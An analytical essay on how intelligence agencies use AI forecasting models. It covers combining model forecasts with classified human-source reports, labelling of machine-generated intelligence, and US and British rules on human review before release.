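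Better evidence of actual use came in September, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also described people using newer versions of ChatGPT, and xAI's Grok, on the Maven Smart System, a military data platform from Palantir. So at least OpenAI's and xAI's models were in use for this work by autumn.

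The Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, is easy to confuse with these systems. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the platform added an OpenAI product on 31 August, after months of security testing. An officer who asks GenAI.mil about the attack should get a forecast made without classified inputs, even though it comes from a government system.

Less is known about what the models on classified networks may read. In March, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reported that the models could read classified data and answer questions about it, but not learn from it. The Pentagon planned to train models on such data in accredited data centres, after a trial with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. In July, the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) criticised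 how little Congress and the public hear about the use of these tools. None of these announcements concerned forecasting.

The CIA has disclosed less than the Pentagon about AI on its classified networks. Its Osiris tool, which thousands of analysts across the agencies were using in 2024, ran only on open-source information. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's technology chief, would not tell Bajak whether the agency used generative AI for anything major on classified networks. The CIA's newer plan to put assistants on all its analysis platforms presumably involves some access to classified information.

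Frequent changes of supplier cause a problem for system testing, because a forecasting record belongs to a particular model. An agency that had spent a year scoring Claude on questions about war would have had to start again with ChatGPT. Access can also end suddenly. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that this happened at the National Security Agency in June with one of Anthropic's models. (The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 also contains orders on model access and data exchange.)

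### How much one secret report changes the forecast

Suppose the agency has an agent in A's defence ministry, and he reports that the general staff has set a date for the attack. The agency expects such a report 40% of the time if A is going to attack. It expects one 10% of the time if A is not, since staffs also set dates for exercises and for plans that leaders later drop. The report is therefore four times as likely if an attack is coming. To update the forecast, the analyst turns the model's 30% into odds, multiplies by four, and turns the result back into a probability:

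0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43

0.43 × 4 = 1.71

1.71 / (1 + 1.71) = 0.63

The model's 30% was reasonable on its own evidence, but the agency should now say 63%.

But A may be bluffing to win concessions, and may have let the agent see a false date. If A bluffs often enough that such a report would arrive 33% of the time when no attack is coming, the report is only 0.40 / 0.33 = 1.2 times as likely when one is. The forecast then rises only to 34%. The report contains the same words in both cases. The analyst adds a judgment about how the agent came to see the date and how often A has deceived him before.

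An analyst can also learn from an agent's silence. An honest agent would stay silent 60% of the time before an attack and 90% of the time otherwise, so silence lowers the forecast probability of an attack from 30% to 22%. A model with no information about the agent can't make that adjustment.

The table gives the average effect on the Brier score (lower is better), assuming that the model's 30% is well calibrated.

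| Situation | Forecast if he reports | Forecast if he is silent | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30% | 30% | 0.210 |
| Agent is honest, analyst trusts him | 63% | 22% | 0.184 |
| A deceives the agent, analyst allows for it | 34% | 28% | 0.209 |
| A deceives the agent, analyst trusts him | 63% | 22% | 0.241 |

Reports from an honest agent improve the Brier score by 0.026, while reports from an agent whom A controls barely improve it. An analyst who trusts the deceived agent forecasts less accurately than the model does without that agent's reports. A can also plant newspaper stories, which could mislead the model.

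### Counting the same report twice

The analyst also has to know what evidence the model has already taken into account. Suppose its 30% forecast includes a public report that military hospitals have recalled their reserve doctors, and that the model treated such a recall as twice as likely before an attack as at other times. Without that report, it would have forecast 18%. If the analyst doubles the odds again for the recall, she gets 46%. Adding the honest agent's report then brings her to 77% instead of 63%.

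Because a report is classified, an analyst may not notice that it repeats evidence the model has already used. An intercepted call in which a colonel complains about finding beds for the doctors is secret, but it adds very little to a newspaper report that they are back. An article quoting "Western officials" may also come from the same agent as a secret report, in which case the model has already used his information without any indication that it was his. In each case, the analyst should ask how much more likely the secret report is when an attack is coming than when one is not, given everything the model has already used. The colonel's call may be only slightly more likely.

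She can find out part of this by reading the model's list of documents or by rerunning the model without the article about the doctors. A model on the classified network could weigh the call and the article together, but it might count them as two separate pieces of evidence.

Software that averages the two forecasts would make a different mistake. Suppose the analyst and the model both start from a base rate of 20%. The model uses the public news and reaches 30%, while the analyst uses only the agent's report and reaches 50%. Their average is 40%, but if the public news and the agent's report are independent, the evidence together supports 63%. Averaging works best when two forecasters saw much the same evidence and made different mistakes, so when they hold different evidence, somebody has to combine the evidence itself.

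### Whether access to secrets has improved forecasts

The best-known attempt to measure the value of classified information comes from the intelligence agencies' own experiments with crowd forecasting. The agencies sponsored a prediction market and an algorithm for combining people's answers to polls, as Samotin and colleagues describe. The market ran on a classified network, where officials used points to buy and sell shares in events, and the price served as the group's forecast. Goldstein and colleagues compared the market's forecasts with those of the Good Judgment Project, a team of outside volunteers in the agencies' public tournament. According to the popular account, superforecasters relying on newspapers beat analysts with access to classified information by about 30%.

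That version overstates the result. Oliver points out in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the study was not about superforecasters. For its 139 questions, the outsiders' forecasts came from All Surveys Logit, a method that combined recent answers from selected participants in the project's polls. Only a fraction of the thousands of poll participants were superforecasters.

The insiders traded in a market, while the outsiders answered polls that an algorithm combined. Well-designed polls beat markets in the same tournament, so some of the outsiders' advantage probably came from the method. The questions may also have favoured outsiders, because a public tournament needs outcomes that anyone can check. Access to secrets was not enough to overcome a weaker method on those questions, but secrets may still have helped, and the comparison provides little evidence about forecasting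 a surprise attack.

A second dispute is over whether the same market forecast more accurately than traditional intelligence reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, concluded that the market was significantly more accurate, and suggested that the wisdom of crowds might be the reason. To score the reports numerically, they had five analysts who had no part in the reports give their own forecasts on each question, then estimate the probability the report implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, replied that their conclusion was premature.

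The estimates are an obvious potential source of error. An analyst who has just forecast a 70% chance might read "a serious possibility" as 70%, while someone else reads it as 40%. If the event does not happen, the same sentence scores 0.49 on the first reading and 0.16 on the second. Because both the market and the reports came from inside the intelligence community, the comparison mainly tests ways of combining opinions.

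In Stastny and Lehner's study, reading the reports did not make the five analysts more accurate on average. But when an analyst moved her forecast in the opposite direction from the one a report implied, she tended to move it closer to the truth. The evidence in the reports may have been more useful than their conclusions, though five analysts are too few to be sure. If it was, an agency should give a model the underlying reporting as well as the finished reports.

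Four months before Russia launched its full-scale attack on Ukraine, a generative AI system from Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, put the chance of an invasion at 80%, according to Bajak. The company's chief executive says that all its data is open source. That forecast has an excellent Brier score of 0.04. But a customer would need the system's full record to judge it, because if it gave 80% to five possible invasions and only this one happened, its average score would be 0.52, which is worse than always saying 50%.

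An agency could measure the value of its secrets more directly by running the same model twice on each question, once with only public documents and once with classified ones added, and scoring both forecasts. If every question had a source as good as the honest agent in the table, about 150 questions would be enough to distinguish the improvement clearly from luck. Most questions will not have such a source, so a real test would probably need more questions.

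### What only a human source can supply

Even a very good model cannot find facts that leave no trace in public data. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) argues that even if AI greatly improves collection, a "critical residual" will remain that only human sources can obtain, such as the contents of computers with no outside connection and the intentions of foreign leaders. Mulligan now works at RAND and used to be a CIA case officer, whose job is to recruit and run agents. His article is mostly about what agencies should do and makes few claims about current operations.

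Part of his argument is economic. Anyone can now order commercial satellite images that show details about 30 centimetres across, and AI is making such images easier to interpret. Once every government can see the brigades on the border, none gains an edge from it. He compares this with horse racing, where gamblers with good data made fortunes in the 1980s. Now every serious gambler has the data and the odds already reflect it, so an edge has to come from something else. This is a good argument for the value of spies in competition with other states, but it has less to do with accuracy, since the 30% forecast is no less accurate because A's neighbour can produce it too.

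His argument about corroboration matters more for forecasting. He imagines a country that hides each important phone call among ten AI-generated fakes. Eavesdroppers could record all of them, but only one in eleven would be real, so an intercepted order to attack would hardly change the forecast. A human agent who knew that a certain call took place, but not what anyone said, could make the intercept useful again by identifying the real call.

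AI also helps people fabricate intelligence, as Mulligan acknowledges. An agent who has lost his access could give a language model his colleagues' names, his organisation's structure and his old reports, and get new reports that fit them. A stranger with a plausible job title could fabricate reports without any real material. The analyst may therefore have to trust reports from human sources less, which would move the effect of those reports towards the 34% case.

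If A's president has not yet decided, even the best source in his office can report only that he is undecided, and a forecast of 30% may be about as good as any forecast can be.

### Do readers trust secrets too much?

Readers may give secret information more credit than its content deserves. Travers, Van Boven and Judd report three experiments on this in *The Secrecy Heuristic*. In one, people who made recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information. In another, participants read documents that appeared to come from the State Department and the National Security Council, and rated them more highly when they were secret.

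Van Boven and Judd wrote in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* that one experiment used real policy papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. Across the studies, people also tended to think decisions were wiser and better reasoned when they believed the same information was secret. A related study, *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), argues from two survey experiments that statements by unnamed officials can raise public support for military action because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

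This habit makes some sense. The blog Sources and Methods (2013) notes in its account of the paper that secret information is sometimes better, especially in strategic matters. But relying on the secrecy label is a mistake when the reader can judge the content itself.

The experiments do not show whether readers discount open-source forecasts too much. People rated the same information differently in its secret and public versions, so at least one rating was wrong, but they could have overrated the secret version or underrated the public one. Officials who handle secrets every day may also react differently from other people. Whether a discount is justified probably depends on what is being forecast. The best systems do about as well as superforecasters on elections and oil prices, so a secretary who dismisses such a forecast as "only open source" is probably ignoring useful information.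 He is right to ask what the agency's agents have reported when the forecast concerns a surprise attack.

He could also make the opposite mistake. If a model on a classified network forecasts 30% from newspapers alone, the number may still appear under a "Secret" banner, and he may assume that it is based partly on classified intelligence.

Distrust of machines adds to these difficulties. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, told Bajak that she doubted any president would accept "the black box just told me so" as an explanation. Public sources help here because the secretary's staff can open every article behind an open-source forecast, while they may never be allowed to see the agent's report.

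### What to print beside the number

A reader can decide how far to discount a forecast only if he knows what went into it. Mulchandani made a similar point in 2024, when he told Bajak that analysts must be able to mark exactly where information comes from. For the attack, a note might read:

> The forecast probability is 30% (odds of 3 to 7). The model searched only public sources, up to 06:00 on 1 December, and did not search classified reporting. It used forty articles from eleven independent sources. The main evidence was the presence of brigades near the border and the recall of reserve doctors.

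The secretary can check the time to see whether the forecast was made before last night's news. The count of independent sources keeps readers from mistaking forty copies of one story for forty separate reports. The analyst can see from the main evidence that the forecast already includes the doctors, so she doesn't count them again. If she believes the agent, she can multiply the odds by four.

The last sentence has to appear on every public-source forecast, whether or not the agency holds a relevant secret. If the agency printed it only when a compartment contained something important, the sentence would reveal that. The secretary therefore learns only that secret reports could exist, and has to ask someone with access whether they do.

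If the agency sends an official the forecast without a person reviewing it first, he may combine the evidence himself. He might read the machine's 30% and then, on the next page, an analyst's judgment that an attack is "likely". He cannot easily tell how much of that judgment is based on the agent's report and how much on the doctors' evidence, which the model has already counted. Software could combine the evidence for him, but it would need access to the agent's compartment, and the agency would then have to protect the new forecast as carefully as the agent's report. The agency could send a forecast based on public sources to hundreds of officials, but might have to limit one that used the agent's report to the few people allowed to know what the agent said.

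## American rules and releases of machine-written intelligence

From October 2024, American rules would have let an agency send officials a forecast that no analyst had read, if it warned them. President Biden set his policy on AI in national security in a memorandum known as NSM-25, and the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) gave the detailed instructions.

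### The warning rule

The framework prohibited nine uses of AI. One was to remove people from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Another was to "produce and disseminate reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs" without a warning that made this clear to readers. The secretary of defence could therefore have received the model's forecast of a 30% chance of an attack with a notice that a machine alone had produced it. The notice did not have to mention the model's track record or the evidence behind the forecast.

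Lawyers could have argued over what "solely" meant. An agency might have dropped the warning because an analyst had approved the forecast, even if she had barely read it, though a warning would have been especially useful in that case. It is also unclear how far the duty applied after a forecast was released. A staff officer could easily have copied "30%" into his own slides without the notice.

### Duties for high-impact uses

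The framework also presumed that using AI as the "sole means" of producing and disseminating finished intelligence was a high-impact use, subject to further duties. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin meeting them.

The agency would have started with a written assessment of the attack model's purpose, benefits, risks and possible failures, and of the quality of its data. It was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. For forecasting, that comparison requires scores for the analysts' own forecasts, and agencies have been slow to collect those scores. The agency was not to use the model unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

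The agency then had to test the model in realistic conditions. A trial on live questions would have met this requirement better than a test on old ones. The framework encouraged limited releases as the final stage of testing. Someone outside the development team also had to evaluate the model for its intended use, though only "to the extent practicable".

The model's operators also needed training in its limitations and expected failures, and the agency had to reduce the risk that they would rely on it too much. Staff needed a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses. The agency had to make clear who was accountable, keep testing the model after release, and periodically review whether the model's risks or the agency's needs had changed.

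None of this clearly required a person to read each forecast. The framework called for "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight", and an agency could have argued that an official who checked the model's scores every week and could withdraw the model met that requirement. In effect, the framework required agencies to test the system but largely let them decide whether to review individual forecasts. It also set no minimum accuracy, so the agency would have had to decide what Brier score was good enough.

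A forecast could be high-impact even if an analyst had approved it. The general definition covered any AI output that served as a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. If the secretary mobilised troops mainly because of the model's 30% forecast, that use could have met the definition.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of these duties for up to a year and renew the waiver. The officer had to explain in writing why the duty would increase certain risks, seriously impede critical operations or gravely damage national security. The department head and the president's national security adviser had to be told of the waiver within three days. Waivers applied to the duties for high-impact uses and not to the nine prohibitions, so an officer could have excused the attack model from independent evaluation but could not have waived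 the warning to readers.

Agencies also had to send the national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact AI uses. The director of national intelligence was to publish only the total number of waivers and how many were still active. The White House might therefore have known that an agency was releasing AI-only analysis, while the public saw only the waiver counts.

### "No human hands"

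In June 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and other information about places, described a label much like the warning in the framework. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth told a conference that the agency now put AI-generated products in a standard template marked "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He said that no human hands took part in sending them out, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. The readers he had in mind included military commanders, the secretary of defence and the president.

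NGA's label includes a matrix that shows whether a machine handled the dissemination of an image or its exploitation, which means finding and interpreting what is in it. Who sends a finding does not show whether anyone checked it. Software might count 40 tanks at a barracks and send out the figure after an analyst has confirmed it, or an officer might email a software count that nobody has checked. NGA's software fills in the label from information about the product. The agency would not release a picture of the template or its full wording, so outsiders cannot see how clearly it separates the two cases.

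Whitworth said that some products were "100 percent machine-generated" and untouched by human hands. This is the clearest public statement that an American agency has routinely released unvetted machine output, but he was describing image analysis. Anyone with the same picture can recount the tanks in it that afternoon, whereas nobody can check a 90-day attack forecast against its outcome until the attack happens or the 90 days are over. An agency can also test counting software quickly by comparing its counts with those of experienced analysts on thousands of pictures.

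NGA's reason for using machines is also specific to its work. Whitworth said the agency had more data than any other intelligence agency and needed help with it. No staff could examine every image of most of the planet's surface, but a few analysts could read fifty forecasts a week.

Whitworth also said that a human may need to double-check the model in work on targeting, safety of navigation and warning. A forecast that one state will attack another within 90 days is a warning. NGA's practice therefore offers little precedent for sending the secretary the 30% forecast before anyone has read it, and its director's caution weighs against doing so.

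### What a label does to a reader

Whitworth hoped the label would help readers assess a product and perhaps ask more questions. It might instead lead them to dismiss sound work. Suppose the secretary thinks the chance of an attack is 10% before he sees the model's forecast of 30%. He would move nine-tenths of the way towards the model's figure, to 28%, if the forecast had no label, but only halfway, to 20%, if it had one.

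| True chance of attack | Penalty without the label (he believes 28%) | Penalty with the label (he believes 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, so the model is right | 0.0004 | 0.0100 |
| 10%, because the model misread the question | 0.0324 | 0.0100 |

The penalties are the avoidable part of his expected Brier score. If a share q of the model's forecasts is faulty in this way, his average penalty without the label is 0.0004 + 0.032q, which exceeds 0.01 only when q is above 0.3. The label therefore improves his judgment on average only if more than 30% of the model's forecasts are badly wrong, and an agency should already have withdrawn a model that poor.

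In this example, every forecast carries the same label, so the label does not help the secretary tell a good forecast from a bad one. If it also gave the number of independent reports and the model's record on similar questions, he could discount the weaker forecasts. Even without those details, a machine-generated label could keep him from assuming that an analyst has added information from the agency's secret sources.

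Descriptions of a system can change how far people follow it. In the aircraft experiment at West Point, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That result concerns a claim of testing and does not settle how the label "machine-generated" affects an experienced official reading a forecast. An agency could find out by giving comparable officials the same forecasts under different labels and asking each for a probability. It should then score those probabilities for accuracy, because a label that lowers officials' reported trust might also make their forecasts worse.

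### The CIA's first report produced by AI

On 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told a conference held by the think tank SCSP that the agency had produced an intelligence report with AI for the first time. Published accounts disagree about how much of the report the AI produced. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says the CIA had used AI "to generate an intelligence report". Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), a repost of Politico's article, calls it the agency's "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". Semafor made the strongest claim, describing a report written without human involvement. The Decoder called it "fully autonomous" but was summarising Politico, so its article is not independent confirmation.

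The weakest description comes from the conference's host, SCSP, whose summary of the event, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, refers to the CIA's "first-ever AI-assisted intelligence report". "AI-assisted" is hard to reconcile with "autonomous". It would also be a strange first to announce, because thousands of analysts across the agencies were already using the CIA's Osiris tool in 2024. The summary's writer may have chosen the phrase loosely, or the reporters may have made too much of a remark.

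It is also unclear whether the report was raw reporting or finished intelligence. *The Silent Revolution* (2026), another attendee's account in Legal Tech Monitor, describes it as a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs agents. If that is right, the machine may have turned an officer's notes of a meeting with an agent into a standard report, which would be raw reporting. Politico, by contrast, presented the report as part of the CIA's move to use AI in analysis. Without confirmation from the agency, one attendee's description is weak evidence for choosing between the two accounts.

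The accounts do not give the report's subject or readers, or establish whether it contained a forecast or whether anyone checked it before release. The word "autonomous" describes only who wrote the report, so a supervisor could still have read it. The agency produced the report while the 2024 framework was still in force, so it should have warned readers if it released analysis based solely on AI outputs, but the accounts do not mention a warning.

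An official text of Ellis's talk might settle some of this, but the CIA's list of speeches, *News and Stories*, had no transcript among its newest items in July 2026. SCSP directed readers to videos of the summit, which may include his exact words, but the report itself would still be secret.

### AI co-workers

Ellis said the CIA plans to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within a couple of years. According to Defense One, he said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) also reported that people will remain part of the process.

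Drafting a key judgment usually requires some analysis. In a product about the attack, for example, the key judgment is the sentence that calls it "unlikely". An analyst who starts from the machine's sentence will probably share more of its errors, unless she records her own probability first. Using software to compare drafts with the standards seems safer, since it can easily detect that a product has no alternative hypothesis. But software that checks its own draft may miss its own mistakes.

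Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, with AI as an "autonomous mission partner". Legal Tech Monitor describes this as a move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop". Usually, a person in the loop approves each output, while a person on the loop supervises the system and intervenes when something looks wrong. If an officer managed ten agents that each made 40 forecasts a day, reading every forecast for three minutes would take her 20 hours. She would have to read a sample or rely on software to choose which ones she reads.

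Ellis also said that humans would make the key decisions, and other CIA officials have used similar language. In April 2025, an official named Raman said the agency understood "when it's important to have a human in the loop" (The Washington Times, 2025), which allows for cases in which it is not important. In June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe promised to take "smart risks" and said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology, according to CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026). He added that good intelligence would always need good judgment and that "only people can decide which path to follow". He did not mention the AI-produced report.

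These promises leave open whether releasing a forecast counts as a key decision. The secretary's order to move troops obviously does. But an agency could leave that order to him and still show him a model's unreviewed forecast beforehand. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive who spoke at the same summit as Ellis, addressed the release of outputs more directly. According to SCSP's summary, he thought analysts should be free to experiment widely without exposing policymakers to unrefined outputs.

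The CIA has continued to enforce its analytic standards. In February 2026, after an internal review led by Ellis, Ratcliffe ordered 19 products retracted or substantially revised. According to the CIA (2026), they had failed to meet tradecraft standards and to stay independent of politics. A finished product written by a machine would presumably have to meet the same standards.

### How NSPM-11 changed the rules

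On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum does not name the 2024 framework, but the White House had issued that framework to fulfil a section of NSM-25, so "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it. If it does, the duty to warn readers about AI-only analysis no longer applies across the government, and neither does the presumption that producing finished intelligence by AI alone is high-impact.

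NSPM-11 neither requires warning labels nor forbids them, so NGA can keep its template and another agency can adopt one. An agency that sends the secretary an unlabelled machine forecast of 30% no longer breaks a presidential prohibition, though a newer policy or another rule might forbid it.

NSPM-11 requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it requires agencies to evaluate and verify that AI. This is broader than the old framework, whose detailed duties were mandatory only for certain categories of use, but much less specific. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. That definition suits equipment better than forecasts, because no single outcome can show that a 30% forecast has failed. An agency would have to write its own requirement, such as that events the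 model rates at 30% should happen between 25% and 35% of the time over several hundred questions.

Commanders and agency heads remain accountable, but the accountability paragraph is about censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. An agency head could meet all of its requirements and still release badly calibrated forecasts.

### The documents that were to follow

NSPM-11 left much of the detail to later documents. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems had until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems. A classified annex was due the same day. Ten days after Trump signed NSPM-11, Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* that the committee was being rebuilt.

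Neither document seems to have drawn press coverage by early October, but that is only weak evidence that they were late. A classified annex can go to the agencies without an announcement, and the administration has quietly released at least one departmental AI policy. A change of vocabulary also makes the documents harder to find. Trump has told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*.

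By 3 October, the director of national intelligence and the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, were to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Two White House and cyber officials would review the methods before publication, "where appropriate". Officials could therefore have met the deadline by submitting a draft, without publishing anything.

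The governance policy matters most for unvetted forecasts because it could restore the warning rule. NSPM-11 directs the policy's drafters to stay close to OMB's M-25-21, which governs AI in ordinary government systems, where appropriate. The result may resemble a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) definition that refers to M-25-21. It classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. An attack forecast might qualify if the secretary moved a fleet because of it, but probably not if he treated it as one of ten considerations. The 2024 framework instead presumed that AI-only finished intelligence was high-impact, regardless of how the reader used it.

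### What still binds an agency

ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards, does not depend on NSM-25. It requires a product to include a description of its methods, and an agency would have to read the rule loosely to leave a model out of that description. This is probably the closest surviving equivalent of the warning requirement, though it does not require a notice readers would see at a glance.

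ICD 505, the newer directive on AI, took its minimum risk practices from NSM-25, a memorandum that no longer has any force. The directive's rule that staff stay accountable can stand without that memorandum. NSPM-11 tells agency heads to update their policies once the new guidance has been issued, which suggests that existing agency policies stand until then. An official could cite those policies to stop an untested forecasting model, but a colleague who wanted to release it could reply that the risk practices came from a memorandum no longer in force.

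Trump's memorandum also cannot repeal a statute, so any duty that Congress has placed on the agencies by law remains in force.

### Critics and supporters of the change

The administration argues that the old policy was slowing agencies down. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 an outdated document that burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. It does not discuss the warning rule. Neither complaint fits that rule well, since printing a notice on a report takes little effort and works with any vendor's model. The case against the high-impact duties is stronger, because an independent evaluation can take months and the model may be out of date by the time it is finished.

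The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 has very few concrete steps, unlike the document it replaced. The old framework listed prohibited uses, high-impact uses and minimum practices, and EPIC says the new memorandum provides no such framework. EPIC was mainly concerned with civil liberties, but its description is also accurate for intelligence analysis.

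Some outside readers were more favourable. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the directive treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, citing its standard testing methods, test range and independent evaluation. He also wanted Congress to put the directive's main elements into law. Rocco, writing for an advocacy group in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the directive's plans for updated policies and more technical staff.

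Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) falls between these two assessments. It notes that NSPM-11 keeps the language of human accountability but drops layered review before deployment. It considers the means of enforcing that accountability weak because the burden falls on commanders and agency heads, with no dedicated oversight body. It also notes that the memorandum assumes agencies can pursue speed and safety at the same time.

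Forecasts need testing before release because questions with a 90-day horizon can take 90 days to settle. If the agency releases forecasts while it collects those results, the secretary is relying on an untested model. Nguyen's reading is therefore reassuring only if agencies finish a reasonable amount of testing before they deploy. NSPM-11 allows that sequence but, unlike the 2024 framework, does not require it.

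### An early departmental policy

In September 2026, DHS put into effect a revised AI directive that covers its intelligence elements and national security systems. The directive now requires human oversight when a use of AI is high-impact, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The previous version also required it whenever AI served significant or final agency decisions.

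The directive still bars the department from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, civil penalties or denials of benefits. These are actions against particular people, so the prohibition would not stop an intelligence office from releasing a forecast of unrest abroad.

The new version also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a prohibition, if the waiver is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. The officer must consult relevant officials and document the reasons. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the waivers need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress and no expiry date. Under the 2024 framework, a waiver lasted at most a year before renewal and could not lift a prohibition. If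 DHS added a rule requiring a warning on AI-only analysis, its chief AI officer could waive it unless a government-wide policy also required the warning.

### Whether policymakers already receive unvetted forecasts

These disclosures do not show that any American agency routinely sends policymakers forecasts that no analyst has checked. NGA has described routinely releasing work without human involvement, but that work is image analysis. The CIA has announced a report produced by AI, but the public cannot tell whether it contained a forecast or whether anyone read it before it was released.

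The closest claim about forecasts comes from Rhombus Power, the vendor that put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 80%. The company says it has alerted government customers to imminent missile launches, according to Fortune (2024). Such an alert is a forecast, and a machine may well have produced it. But the company did not name the customers, so they could be analysts who check each alert before anything reaches a policymaker, or duty officers who pass it straight on.

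The lack of a public case is limited evidence that no secret one exists. NGA's label became public because its director chose to talk about it, and a forecasting service on a classified network could run for years without any official mentioning it publicly. The yearly inventories under the 2024 framework should have recorded any use of AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence, but agencies sent them to the national security adviser and did not have to publish them.

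## How other governments and institutions use unreviewed forecasts

Outside the United States, the clearest public examples of forecasts that nobody reads before release come from researchers and aid agencies. British intelligence bodies have studied how senior officials react to machine-derived intelligence, but under their published procedures, analysts and a committee still review it before it reaches ministers.

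### The Turing Institute's study for British intelligence

According to the Cabinet Office's April 2024 press release, *Alan Turing Institute*, the study was commissioned by Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which drafts assessments for ministers, and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, carried it out. CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) covers seven months of research, ending in January 2024. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people from assessment bodies, agencies and other departments. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials dealt with a simulated threat to an election.

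The officials in the exercise received invented results from a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The study therefore tested how they handled machine-generated results about the present, not the probability of a future event.

They trusted it less than they trust ordinary sources. CETaS reports that they examined the machine's results much more closely than other intelligence, and that all of them were uncomfortable with a model nobody could interpret. They thought AI was better at detecting that something had happened than at explaining why. They would have used its findings to start an investigation, but not as the only grounds for a high-stakes decision. A 30% forecast of an attack would probably have met at least as much resistance, because it depends on a judgment about what A's leaders will do.

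The officials also differed widely in how much they understood. A few wanted to know how the developers had trained and evaluated the model. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left the others out of parts of it. In a real meeting, the minister responsible for the decision might be one of those left out.

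These results describe what officials said they needed, not how well they judged uncertainty. The exercise didn't measure how often officials relied on good machine findings rather than bad ones. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which CETaS acknowledges may have changed their behaviour. Officials may ask for more assurance under observation than they would in their usual work.

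The study also warns about the order in which a reader receives information. In one hypothetical example, an early AI-based report predicts an imminent attack, and decision-makers stay close to that prediction even after human analysts find a lower risk. This matters to any agency that wants to release a forecast at once and review it later. If a minister reads a forecast of 30% on Monday and an analyst corrects it to 10% on Wednesday, the minister may still have a figure near 20% in mind on Thursday.

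### What the study recommended

CETaS wanted the analyst to remain responsible for evaluating the model, and proposed a way for her to sum up that evaluation for the reader. She would use technical measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, to judge the model's accuracy and past consistency, and combine the two into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help her choose the probability term and the statement of confidence that the minister sees.

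Condensing the measures this way makes a report easier to read, but it can hide a recent decline. One model might have a Brier score of 0.10 in each of four quarters, while another scores 0.08 in the first three and 0.16 in the last. Both average 0.10, but the second may have stopped working, and the minister won't learn that if the analyst only marks it down slightly for inconsistency. CETaS cites research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, so this is a realistic worry.

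Another proposal was to give technical details only to readers who ask for them. The main report would stay readable for everyone, and an annex would cover the model's performance and limits. Ministers and their staff would get basic training, and experts would offer short briefings just before important meetings. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for British analysts, would write guidance on how to describe AI-related uncertainty and when to tell readers that analysts had used AI. This guidance would leave many minor uses unlabelled, unlike the American rule of 2024, which required a warning on analysis based solely on AI.

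The CETaS recommendation most relevant to unvetted forecasts was a formal accreditation programme. At the time, the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI in intelligence assessment. CETaS proposed that a central programme check each system's robustness, security, transparency and record of bias, and that each agency then approve the system for a particular problem. Approving systems for particular problems makes sense for forecasting, because a model might deserve approval for questions about elections but not wars. Accreditation is a form of system testing, however, and CETaS did not suggest that it should replace the analyst.

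### What British bodies have done since

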